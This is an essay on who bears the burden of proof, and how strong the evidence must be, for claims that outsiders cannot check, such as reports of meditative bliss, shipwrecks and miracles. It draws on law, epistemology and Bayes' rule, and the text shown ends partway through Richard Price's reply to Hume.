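# Burden of proof and the strength of evidence for claims that outsiders cannot check

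## Which claims outsiders cannot check, and how evidence is measured

Some factual claims, such as a patient's report of pain or a sole survivor's account of a shipwreck, concern things that only the speaker could observe. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and the law of evidence both have to settle who must support such claims and how strong the support must be. In this report, the insider is the person with direct access to the fact, and an outsider is anyone who has only the insider's word and some indirect signs.

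Buddhists hold that meditation can lead to *jhana*, a state of extreme bliss that ends with the session. In 2022 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander relayed one man's account of it in *Nick Cammarata On Jhana*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cammarata said the bliss was orders of magnitude better than even amazing sex, came on demand, had no side effects and was not addictive. Only he can observe whether this is true, which raises the question of what would justify anyone else in believing him.

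In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander counted 21 commenters who said they had experienced jhana and 7 who were pretty sure it was not real as described. One doubter, writing as Drethelin, argued that a child can at least look at the emperor with no clothes, whereas meditators only make statements about their internal state, and win admiration by making them. Alexander replied that people trust reports of migraine, which are also mostly introspection.

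### Four kinds of claim

Pain and bliss are inner states that only the person having them can observe directly, but brain recordings could provide some check on what that person reports. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) recorded one experienced meditator with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which picks up electrical activity at the scalp. They found changes in 11 brain regions associated with what meditators report, and the changes came promptly after he entered jhana. This is thin evidence because it comes from one subject. It also still depends indirectly on reports, since researchers interpret activity in these regions partly by what other people said they felt while the regions were active. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) studied the same states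 with a 7-tesla scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than hospitals normally use.

The other way to check such a claim is for the outsider to try to reproduce the experience. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Resident Contrarian On Unfalsifiable Internal States*, Alexander counted as part of his evidence the promise that he could reproduce the result himself if he tried hard enough. Someone who does so can observe his own jhana directly, but still not Cammarata's.

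Closed records, such as secret files and withheld trial data, are different because their keeper could release them and make the claim checkable. Sometimes a court or a regulator can force the release. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, mention people who alleged that climate scientists agreed with one another only to keep their funding. Outsiders could not check the scientists' correspondence until private emails from the University of East Anglia came out. Pigliucci and Boudry judge that the affair gave more evidence of paranoia among the accusers than of misconduct among the scientists.

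Claims about past events with few witnesses are hard to check because nobody can rerun the event. Leggatt (2023), in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses the *Popi M*, a ship that sank suddenly in deep water in the Mediterranean, in near perfect weather, after water poured into the engine room through a large opening in the hull. The owners suggested that a submarine had struck her, and the insurers blamed years of wear and tear. Outsiders can check such a claim only if someone finds new evidence, such as a survey of the wreck or a second witness, and the chance of that usually shrinks with time.

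The last kind of claim concerns things nobody can reach, so it has no insiders. The standard example is Bertrand Russell's teapot, which he imagined in orbit around the sun. Someone who says it exists has no better access to the evidence than someone who denies it. Life on distant planets is a more serious case, since astronomers find it quite plausible but cannot yet go and look. Better instruments might settle such questions one day, but the claimant has no special power to make that happen sooner. The teapot claim is still definite, because a good enough search would either find a teapot or fail to find one, whereas the holder of an untestable claim would keep it whatever anyone observed.

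The kinds can overlap. Bliss that someone felt last Tuesday is both an inner state and a past event, so a claim about it also depends on the insider's memory.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The party that bears the burden of proof must supply evidence, and loses if that evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim or acts on it. Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* sets out the two main standards in common-law courts. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, a party must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which lawyers commonly take to mean "more likely than not". The burden and the standard can vary separately, so a legislature could raise the civil standard without changing who bears the burden.

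Outside the courts, people often conflate the burden of proof (who must provide evidence) with the standard of proof (how much evidence is enough). For the philosophers Dare and Kingsbury, in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, having a heavier burden than an opponent means having to provide better evidence or arguments. Alexander does something similar on Astral Codex Ten when he writes that telepathy and talking with the dead carry a "very high burden of proof" because they break the known laws of physics. He is referring to how much evidence would be enough, which is the standard.

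Leggatt sees the burden of proof as a default rule for cases where the evidence is too poor to support a finding either way, rather than as a way to break ties. He doubts that real ties occur, since nobody can weigh evidence finely enough to find two stories exactly equal. He draws instead on the *Popi M*, in which the trial judge accepted the owners' submarine theory even though he thought it improbable. The judge felt obliged to choose, and he thought he could effectively rule out the insurers' account of how the plating had failed. The House of Lords reversed him because he had overlooked a third option, which was to find the owners' case not proved.

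Leggatt goes further and proposes that the standard of proof concerns how probable the evidence makes a claim, while the burden of proof concerns whether there is enough evidence to judge by. He gave his audience a puzzle in which a blue bus negligently runs someone down, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of those who voted thought this was enough to prove the case. Leggatt thinks it is not, because although the bus was probably the defendant's, too much evidence is missing, such as routes and timetables.

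Leggatt's second example is less convincing. A jar holds 100 marbles, each black or white. A sample of 20 contains 13 black marbles, and a sample of 70 contains 40. Leggatt says that the larger sample makes a black majority in the jar less probable, because the black share drops from 65% to about 57%, but gives the conclusion a firmer basis. On any ordinary assumption about how he filled the jar, however, the larger sample makes a black majority more probable as well as better founded. For white to draw level after the small sample, 43 of the 80 unseen marbles would have to be white. After the large sample, it would take 20 of the remaining 30, which is a larger share. The bus case still gives his distinction some support, but the amount of evidence and the probability are harder to separate than he suggests.

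Courts need a burden of proof partly because they must reach a decision. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a House of Lords case about alleged sexual abuse within a family, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. If the party with the burden fails to meet it, the court treats the event as not having happened. An outsider reading about jhana doesn't have to decide whether the claim is true. He can give it a one-in-three chance, so it is more useful for him to ask how much each piece of evidence should change his estimate.

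### The event and the report

Someone who makes a claim that outsiders cannot check first has to say what the evidence is, and it is nearly always a report. Pigliucci and Boudry separate hypothesis from observation in their example of flying saucers. The hypothesis is that alien spaceships regularly visit the earth, while the observation is only that a number of people have reported flying saucers. A sceptic can accept that all those reports exist and still ask what produced them.

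An English family case that Leggatt recounts shows what goes wrong when a court skips this step. A baby in hospital depended on a constant supply of oxygen, and the question was whether the mother had deliberately switched it off. There were three possibilities: a nurse was mistaken in thinking that the tap had been off, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had done it on purpose. The judge, Mostyn, offered some figures purely as an illustration. He supposed a 55% probability that someone turned off the tap and, if someone did, a 60% probability that it was the student nurse and 40% that it was the mother. A court that first found as fact that the tap had been turned off would go on to blame the student nurse. But the probability that she did it is 60% of 55%, or 33%. The probability that the mother did it is 22%, and there is a 45% chance that nobody turned off the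 tap, so no single account reaches 50%.

The gap between event and report looks narrower for inner states. In Astral Codex Ten's *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?*, Alexander maintained that someone who says he is not hungry is either right or lying. Commenters replied that some people say this honestly, then eat a meal and realise how hungry they had been. Even if Alexander is right about the moment itself, people can still misremember or misdescribe it. One sceptic on his blog knew people who embellished stories of events he had taken part in until he could not recognise them, and found that these were often the same people who reported amazing spiritual experiences. Another commenter, Benjamin Todd, wrote that several teachers had told him he had been in the jhanas, but that to him they felt "kinda nice". Someone may therefore be right that they reached jhana but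 wrong that "it was better than sex", so an outsider should weigh the two claims separately.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Some judges have objected to attaching probabilities to past events. Lord Justice Toulson held that one cannot properly say there is a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not. Leggatt answers with the example of two coins that have been tossed and hidden. The probability that both show heads is 25%. If one coin is uncovered and shows heads, the probability rises to 50%. The coins are the same, but the observer knows more about them. Probability in this sense measures how far a body of evidence supports a claim, so it applies to claims about a sunken ship or a stranger's bliss as well as to forecasts of tomorrow's weather.

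Bayes' rule says how new evidence should change such a probability. Its simplest form uses odds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines as the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has 7 chances in 12. The rule is then:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before counting the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

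Suppose the prior odds on a claim are 1 to 1,000, and the evidence is one person's report. Suppose also that a person in that position would make the report half the time if the claim were true, and once in 200 times if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.005, or 100. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, so the claim is still ten times as likely to be false as true. If the prior odds had been even, the same report would have raised them to 100 to 1. People usually have this arithmetic in mind when they repeat the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

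If the ratio is 1, the person would be equally likely to make the report whether or not it was true, so the outsider's odds should stay at 1 to 1,000. More such reports do not help, because each multiplies the odds by 1. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

Reports with a ratio above 1 add up quickly. A second report with a ratio of 100 would raise the odds in the example from 1:10 to 10:1, but it has that ratio only if it is independent of the first. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes at least three acquaintances who say they have something like multiple personalities. They all belonged to the same role-playing community, and some became interested after another member talked openly about the experience. When one report helps bring about another, the second is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

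The figures in the example are invented, and in most real disputes people would have to invent them too. Leggatt warns that a percentage without a statistical basis looks misleadingly precise. The rule still helps show where two people disagree. A commenter who called self-reported introspection "basically worthless as evidence" was in effect setting the likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who puts jhana in the same category as telepathy is giving it very low prior odds. Alexander disagrees with both. He thinks people's reports of pain and pleasure are generally good evidence, and that physics plainly permits great bliss, since the drug MDMA produces it.

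People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what an outsider may ask of an insider. One old view is that whoever makes a claim bears the burden of proving it. Another is that stranger claims need stronger evidence. Some philosophers of science would set aside any claim that no observation could count against. Defenders of default trust would believe a report unless they had a specific reason to doubt it. Lawyers often require whoever holds the evidence to produce it. Others would set the standard by the harm that would come from wrongly accepting or rejecting the claim. The choice among these views depends partly on two questions of fact: what silence and missing evidence show, and how often doubted reports have proved true once somebody could test them.

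## Whether the person making the claim must prove it

In everyday arguments, people who appeal to the burden of proof usually mean that whoever makes a claim has to support it. The best-known illustration of this view is the orbiting teapot in *Is There a God?* (Russell, 1952), an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed.

Russell complained that religious people often expect sceptics to disprove their doctrines, when believers ought to prove them. He imagined claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars, and adding that it is too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could prove him wrong, but if he then said it was therefore presumptuous to doubt him, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. Yet if ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught it to children, people would think anyone who doubted it eccentric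 and send them to a psychiatrist, or in an earlier age to the Inquisitor.

Bertrand Russell concluded in 1952 only that it is not presumptuous to doubt a doctrine that nobody can refute. This is hard to dispute. Someone who believed whatever nobody could disprove would have to believe both that Russell's imagined teapot orbits the sun and that it doesn't, since nobody could disprove either.

By 1958 Russell was drawing a stronger conclusion, that the Christian God was just as unlikely as the teapot. A lack of proof is not enough to support this. No telescope could find a pebble between the Earth and Mars either, but most people would agree that there are pebbles there, because they know that small debris is common in space. The teapot is unlikely because somebody would have had to make it and launch it.

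The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a similar point in an interview in 2014. He said there was a great deal of evidence against the teapot, because only a country with a space programme could have put it there, no such country was frivolous enough to try, and the launch would have been widely reported. Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, finds another difference. Someone who denies the teapot can agree with someone who believes in it about everything else in the universe, but an atheist and a theist cannot, because the theist thinks the universe is as it is because of God. The atheist has to find some other explanation or hold that there is none.

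The teapot is also a poor model for claims by insiders. The man who says it is there cannot know whether it is, so he would be just as likely to say so if it were not. His claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. A patient's claim that his back hurts is evidence, because people with back pain say this far more often than people without it.

### Dismissal and presumption

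The most quoted statement of the claimant's burden comes from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, in his book *God Is Not Great* (2007): "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." The rule saves time, and it is sound if dismissing a claim means declining to believe it. Suppose someone says that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even, but has not counted them. A listener can decline to believe this and can also decline to believe that the number is odd, but cannot call both claims false, because one of them is true.

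In Philosophy Now's *Where's The Evidence*, the philosopher Michael Antony applies the rule to atheists like Hitchens. If atheism is the belief that there is no God, it needs evidence too. Some atheists reply that they shouldn't be expected to prove a negative, because nobody can. Antony answers that this does not help them, whichever of two meanings they give to "prove".

The rule also applies to insiders less often than it may seem. Nick Cammarata offered no brain scan with his account of jhana, but a person's account of their own experience is itself evidence, even if weak.

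Flew (1972) defended the claimant's burden more carefully in *The Presumption of Atheism*. He wanted the debate about God to begin from what he called negative atheism, the position of someone who is not a theist but need not claim that there is no God. The theist would first have to explain what he means by "God", so that a being could coherently fit the description, and then give sufficient reason to think that such a being exists. By proof, Flew meant any sufficient reason, not only a logical demonstration.

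His model was the presumption of innocence, which sets a court's starting point but not its verdict. English prosecutors overcome this presumption in most trials. George Joseph Smith's conviction for murder did not show that the court had been wrong to presume him innocent. Likewise, a proof that God exists would defeat the presumption of atheism without showing that it was the wrong place to start.

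Theists suspected that a presumption of atheism tilted the debate against them, and Odoj (2014), in *Is “The Presumption of Atheism” in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, also questions the different demands the presumption makes of the two sides. She argues that how much evidence a belief needs depends on the believer's circumstances. But Flew's main argument is more even-handed than his title suggests. He says that inquiry aims at knowledge, and that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer has good grounds for it. This applies to anyone who claims knowledge, including an atheist who claims to know that there is no God. He accepts that, without grounds, the only reasonable positions are negative atheism and agnosticism. So the presumption favours people who have not made up their minds over people who have, and gives no advantage to an atheist who believes there is no God.

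The philosopher John Hick had objected that religious people do not infer God from their experiences any more than other people infer the visible world from theirs, and that it is rational for them to believe what they cannot help believing. Flew agreed that direct access is better than evidence. A husband who sees his wife in bed with a lover no longer needs to infer that she is unfaithful, and his testimony is important evidence for everyone who was not there. But Flew thought that religious experience might not be a way of perceiving anything, and that the believer had to defend the claim that it was. A report of bliss is easier to accept in this respect, since the meditator need not claim to have perceived anything outside himself.

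### Claims that are cheap to make

A practical argument for placing the burden on the claimant is that claims outsiders cannot check are easy to make but very hard to refute. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that to prove that no alien spaceship ever visits the earth, someone would have to monitor the planet's entire surface for a very long time. Even a single sighting takes a lot of work to investigate. Committed sceptics admit that they cannot identify up to 10% of reported UFOs after investigating them, though the true share is probably well below that. A sceptic who agrees to explain every sighting is therefore playing "a mug's game", because believers can produce new sightings faster than he can investigate them, and there will always be a few he cannot explain.

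Pigliucci and Boudry borrow an image from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who compared the side without the burden of proof to a garrison in a strong fort, safe inside but at risk of losing if it marches out to fight in the open. A sceptic who offers his own explanation of an alleged alien sighting runs a similar risk, because if the explanation turns out to be wrong, people may take this as evidence for aliens. Pigliucci and Boudry think he needs to give at most a sketch of how an ordinary explanation might go.

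The same tactic does more harm when the claim is about a person. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused American citizens of communist sympathies on the ground that there was "nothing in the files to disprove" the connection. Hardly anyone could have disproved such a charge. Pigliucci and Boudry note, however, that a biologist reasons in the same form when he assumes that a newly discovered species uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise. The biologist's inference is good because every known species uses DNA. McCarthy had no such background knowledge about the people he accused, and a mistake would have done far more harm.

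Claims that nobody can check are also often incompatible with one another. Flew used this against Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to bet on Christianity because the possible reward is so great. He replied that infinitely many possible systems of the world promise heaven and threaten hell, so picking one without evidence is arbitrary. The probabilities of claims that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1. If twenty such claims have equal support, none of them can be more than 5% likely, and a person who believed each of them until somebody refuted it would hold at least nineteen false beliefs.

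This is a strong argument against believing any one of many rival cosmologies or rival accounts of a shipwreck. It has little force against reports of inner states, because one person can have a migraine while another feels bliss. The argument from effort is limited too. It gives outsiders a good reason not to spend their time on a claim, but a claim that takes little effort to make can still be true, as when a man having a heart attack says that his chest hurts.

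### Positive and negative claims

Many people sum up the claimant's burden in the slogan "she who asserts must prove". *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations* (Bodlović 2020) shows that the slogan is ambiguous. Taken literally, it puts a burden on both people when they assert opposite things. People who want it to burden only one of them may have in mind the person who spoke first, the person challenging an accepted view, or the person making a positive claim. Ordinary intuition seems to put the burden on the person who spoke first. Dare and Kingsbury cite experiments by Jeremy Bailenson in which subjects tended to put it on whoever had started the argument, though Dare and Kingsbury think the subjects were mistaken.

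All three readings put the burden on Cammarata, at least for a Western audience, because he spoke first, challenged what most people believe and made a positive claim. The readings conflict when someone denies an accepted fact. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of Zyklon B, the poison gas that the Nazis used in their extermination camps. Historians make the positive claim that the Nazis used it, and deniers make the negative one. Yet nobody thinks historians have to prove it again whenever someone denies it. They produced the evidence long ago, and the burden is on the denier.

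Pigliucci and Boudry also object that anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one by rewording it. "Some spaceships have visited the earth" is logically equivalent to "it is not true that no spaceship has visited the earth". Flew had already seen this problem in the old legal maxim that the burden lies on the one who affirms. A debating society could word its motion in favour of God's existence or in favour of positive atheism, the belief that there is no God, and either motion would affirm something. He instead adopted the principle that the burden lies on whoever proposes the motion, but admitted that this does not settle who should have to propose it.

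The difficulty of proving that something does not exist depends on how large an area one has to search and how easy the thing is to see, and has little to do with whether the claim is negative. One could object that rewording a claim hides a real difference, since finding a single teapot would prove that there is one, while proving that there is none requires searching everywhere. Russell saw such a difference, and wrote in a 1956 letter, quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 23641*, that "To prove non-existence is almost always impossible." This overstates the difficulty. Pigliucci and Boudry remark that they could easily prove that they did not have a million dollars in their pockets. A teapot in space is hard to rule out because it is small and space is large.

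Pigliucci and Boudry conclude that the burden of proof depends on background knowledge, meaning how plausible a claim is given everything already known. To stop each side from choosing its own starting point, they rely on the consensus of the relevant experts. They count as experts only people whom the scientific community already accepts as such. This excludes ufologists, who might claim to be the experts on UFOs but, in Pigliucci and Boudry's view, have not yet earned that acceptance.

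Expert consensus is a reasonable guide to claims about spaceships, because astronomers and engineers know a good deal about interstellar travel. It is less useful for most insiders' claims, since no expert has an opinion about what a particular man felt on a particular day. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that where there is no expert opinion, the burden arguably falls on whoever makes a new or interesting claim, and that the mistaken rule about positive claims may have come from this. So on their account, too, many insiders would bear the burden, because they are telling people something new.

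### Global and local burdens

A dispute about a claim usually contains smaller disputes. Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish between global and local burdens of proof, following Henry Prakken, who works on the logic of legal argument, and his colleagues. A party has the global burden for what it ultimately wants to establish, and keeps that burden throughout. Local burdens apply to particular steps in the argument and can pass back and forth. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has the global burden. If he says that a defence witness is unreliable because of her financial ties to the defendant, he also has a local burden to show that the ties exist.

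People who accused climate scientists of agreeing with one another to protect their funding bore a local burden of proof. The scientists bore the global burden of showing that human activity was warming the planet. Pigliucci and Boudry say that the scientists have met this burden and that it has shifted to the doubters, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that a global burden is fixed. It would be simpler to say that the scientists have met their burden, and that anyone who wants to overturn the result starts a new dispute as the claimant.

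The distinction matters because people who doubt insiders' claims often make claims of their own without noticing. The commenter who suggested that meditators describe their bliss to win admiration went beyond doubting them and made a claim about their motives, which he could not observe either. Cammarata would still have the global burden of showing that jhana is as good as he says, and the commenter would have the local burden of showing that the wish for admiration accounts for the reports.

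### Whether everyone who asserts something owes reasons

The phrase "burden of proof" came from the courts. According to Cargile, in *On the Burden of Proof*, a judge originally determined the burden and could require one party to prove the claims that the court did not accept as true. Dare and Kingsbury think philosophers went wrong when they took courts and formal debates as models for inquiry in general.

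In a formal debate, even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it, and the adjudicator cannot penalise a factual error that the other team has missed. These rules are sensible for comparing debaters but bad for finding out whether the motion is true. Courts care more about the truth, but they often put other aims first, such as protecting people's rights. In New Zealand, police found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, a campaigner for marijuana law reform. The judge decided that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. If the court had only wanted to know whether Fowlie had marijuana, it could have used the evidence and dealt with the police separately. Dare and Kingsbury read the presumption of innocence in the same way. They think it requires courts to treat the defendant as innocent in order to protect his rights, without claiming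 that he is innocent.

When people only want to know the truth, Dare and Kingsbury say, "the burden of proof is on all of us alike". They think someone who challenges an established theory only appears to have a heavier burden, because the theory's defenders had to meet the same burden and can point to evidence gathered years ago. Dare and Kingsbury allow a few exceptions, where a one-sided burden helps reveal the truth. Tax authorities, for example, make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers have the records.

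Dare and Kingsbury's main example of a misplaced burden of proof is the cause of peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut). In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers, and treated them with bland food and antacids. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved. Marshall had found it in every patient with a duodenal ulcer, and only in patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected his paper for its annual meeting that year, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submitted. Marshall also swallowed the bacteria to give himself gastritis. In 1988 he and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics against the standard treatment, which Dare and Kingsbury say clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role. The US National Institutes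 of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

Dare and Kingsbury blame this delay on doctors who treated the acid theory as true until the evidence against it became overwhelming. They also report the critic Kimball Atwood's reply that the existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, while the antibiotics had some unpleasant ones. A doctor could reasonably have wanted more evidence before changing his prescriptions. But he could have kept prescribing the old drugs while accepting that the bacterium was probably the cause. The six years of delay after the trial are harder to excuse than the five before it, when the evidence was weaker.

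The ulcer case is less helpful for claims that outsiders cannot check. Marshall and Warren could run a trial, and other doctors could repeat it. An equal burden works well when both sides can gather evidence, but no trial could let other people feel Cammarata's bliss or show that he did not feel it.

Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, defends a more precise version of the equal burden, using terms that the philosopher Michael Rescorla introduced in 2009. Egalitarians hold that anyone who asserts something must, if questioned, either support it or take it back. Foundationalists hold that some assertions are privileged, so the speaker need not support them until somebody offers a reason to think they are false. Rescorla listed eight kinds of assertion that might have this privilege, including several typical insiders' claims, such as reports of one's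 feelings ("I feel happy"), perceptions and past ("I have never been to Tasmania"). Foundationalists say that demanding support for such remarks would be odd. Rhode answers that this begs the question, because egalitarians dispute that the demand is out of place.

Foundationalists also object that a stubborn questioner could ask for support for every reason a speaker gave, and then for support for that, until nobody could assert anything. Egalitarians reply that few people do this, and that those who do only illustrate what Rescorla called "the unfortunate fact that there is simply no reasoning with some people". Rhode adds that a speaker who fails to convince such a person does not have to give up the belief.

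Under the egalitarian rule, an insider such as a woman who says she has a headache would have to take back the claim if she could offer no support for it, but she would not have to stop believing it. The rule is still harsh unless her own word counts as some support. Rhode deliberately leaves open how much support is enough, so the argument settles who has the burden of proof but not the standard of proof. It is also confined to academic philosophy and does not extend to, for example, a doctor and a patient. Rhode classified 110 journal articles, found that 95% of them were written to persuade an opponent, and concluded that writers with this aim have to support whatever their opponents question.

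### Having reasons and giving them

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think the two camps are partly talking about different things. They distinguish a burden to possess evidence for one's view from a burden to provide it to others. If the only aim is to find the truth, everyone on either side should have evidence in proportion to their confidence. The three agree with Dare and Kingsbury on this. But the burden to provide evidence is often one-sided, even when everybody wants only the truth, because asking only one side for evidence saves effort. If someone mentions that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody normally asks for evidence, but if a friend denies it, the first speaker is entitled to ask why.

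A person can discharge the burden to provide reasons by giving them, and the burden then shifts to the other side. But the burden to possess reasons never goes away, because a person who has good evidence is still required to have it. Aijaz and colleagues therefore suspect that people who talk about shifting the burden of proof mean the burden to provide reasons.

Insiders, more than almost anyone else, can have good evidence that they cannot pass on to others. If Cammarata's account is right, he has excellent evidence for it because he was there, but he can give readers only a description, which is much weaker evidence. He can therefore be entitled to believe his account while a reader is entitled to doubt it. This also explains why insiders tend to find a demand for proof insulting, and why outsiders who make it are not necessarily accusing anyone of lying.

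None of this yields a general rule for deciding who must speak first or say more. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) looked for one in the law and concluded that all the candidates fail on close examination, whether they are based on the form of a claim, how strongly people believe it or the consequences. He thinks this makes it hard to see how philosophers could resolve many of their most important questions.

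The case of Zyklon B is enough reason to reject a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the positive claim. A rule that protected existing beliefs would have protected the acid theory of ulcers, and it would put the burden on Cammarata in a secular city but on his critics in a Buddhist monastery. A rule based on consequences would require agreement about the consequences, which McCarthy and the people he accused did not have. But an outsider, unlike a court, can leave a question open and so has less need of such a rule.

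### Declining to believe

Rhode treats a person who questions a statement without arguing for its opposite as committed to neither side, so under the egalitarian rule that person has nothing to support. For example, someone can decline to believe in alien visitors without having to explain lights in the sky.

People can easily go further than this without meaning to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, William Rowe describes atheism as "positive disbelief rather than mere suspension of belief". This is the usual sense in philosophy, and it is stronger than Flew's. Likewise, "I don't believe in jhana" can mean that the speaker has no settled opinion or that he thinks the meditators are wrong. If he thinks they are wrong, he should have reasons for that view.

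Aijaz and colleagues distinguish having no opinion from holding that nobody ought to have one, and they think the latter needs evidence like any other position. A person who has never thought about jhana owes nobody an argument, but someone who says the evidence on jhana is too poor for anyone to form a view is making a claim about that evidence and ought to have looked at it.

A lack of good arguments for a claim also does not make it false. The philosophers Eva and Hartmann discuss someone who is an atheist because he knows of no good argument for God. They point out that standard Bayesian theory has no accepted method for updating on the absence of relevant evidence. This does not matter for the teapot, which was extremely unlikely to begin with and still is. But if an outsider gives a claim even odds and learns nothing about it, the odds stay even. He has no grounds to disbelieve it unless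 he had reason to expect that a good argument would have turned up by now.

An insider's report usually gives the outsider some evidence. He can still decline to believe the claim, since a report may raise its probability without making it likely. But if he thinks the claim exactly as likely as before, he is treating the report as having a likelihood ratio of 1. That may be right if the insider has a strong motive to lie or a long record of exaggeration, but it is a judgement about the insider, and the outsider should have grounds for it even if he never has to state them.

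## Whether stranger claims need stronger evidence

If a colleague says he saw a fox on the way to work, people will normally believe him. If he says he saw a dead man come back to life, most people will suspect a mistake or a joke, even though they trust him as much as before. They hold the stranger claim to a higher standard of proof. Probability theory supports this, but it also shows that ordinary evidence can often meet the higher standard.

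### From Hume to Sagan

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known defence of requiring stronger evidence for stranger claims in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He thought that people learn how far to trust witnesses from experience, as they learn everything else about the world. Experience also teaches them that some events are rare and that others, such as the dead returning to life, never seem to happen. Someone who hears a report of such an event must therefore weigh their experience of how reliable witnesses are against their experience of how rarely such events happen, if ever.

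Hume concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous than the event. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. If a man told Hume that he had seen a dead person restored to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the man was lying or mistaken, or that the event had happened, and he would reject the greater miracle. But the philosopher Millican points out in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that the argument treats miracles as an extreme case of improbable events, so the maxim should also apply to events that are merely improbable.

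The French mathematician Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated into English in 1902), wrote that "the more extraordinary the event, the greater the need" for strong proofs. Witnesses can lie or be mistaken, and the less likely the event is, the more likely these explanations become by comparison. Laplace also saw that improbability alone does not make an event extraordinary. If an urn holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones, drawing the white ball would astonish people. If it holds a million different numbers, nobody is astonished to see number 475,813, which is just as improbable. Laplace thought that people sort outcomes into classes and are surprised by those in very small classes. They put the white ball in a class of its own but have no reason to do the same with 475,813.

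The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea as "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos* (1980). The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who had written of "extraordinary proof" in 1975, claimed to have adapted the slogan himself from Hume and Laplace. A contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list found no use of the exact words earlier than Sagan's in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977.

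The slogan leaves open how much evidence is enough, but this follows from Bayes' rule. If a claim has a prior probability of p, evidence makes it more likely than not only if

**likelihood ratio > (1 − p) ÷ p**

A claim with a prior probability of 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99 to become more likely than not, and a claim with a prior of one in a million needs a ratio of nearly a million. Reaching 95% confidence takes a ratio 19 times as large. It follows from Bayes' rule that the lower the prior, the larger the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given level of confidence.

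### A test for a rare disease

In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican imagines a man named Fred who is tested for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who do not. Fred tests positive. In Millican's experience, most people think that someone in Fred's position very probably has the condition.

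Suppose a billion people took the test. A thousand of them would have the condition, and 999 of those would test positive. Of the 999,999,000 people without it, one in a thousand would also test positive, which makes 999,999 false positives. So only about one positive result in 1,002 would be true. Fred's positive result is good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 999, and it makes it about a thousand times more probable that he has the condition. But the condition is so rare that he still almost certainly doesn't have it. A second positive result, from a test that did not share the errors of the first, would raise his chance to about even.

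Hume's maxim gives the right answer here. The test is wrong once in a thousand times and the condition affects one person in a million, so a positive result is much more likely to be an error. If the condition affected more than one person in a thousand, a positive result would be credible. Millican credits Hume with anticipating the base rate fallacy, in which people concentrate on the evidence in front of them and forget how rare the thing is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified this fallacy in the twentieth century.

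People regularly believe reports of one-in-a-million events from sources that make a mistake once in a thousand times, and they are usually right. So a report can be believable even when the event is much rarer than the source's mistakes.

### The newspaper and the lottery

Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's paper on probability, answered Hume in a 1767 dissertation, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price pointed out that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, yet ordinary testimony is enough to convince people of it. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three when it reports unusual facts, such as a man reaching his hundredth year, a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. A reader who rejected nine such reports because newspapers make mistakes more often than women have triplets would reject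 six true ones.

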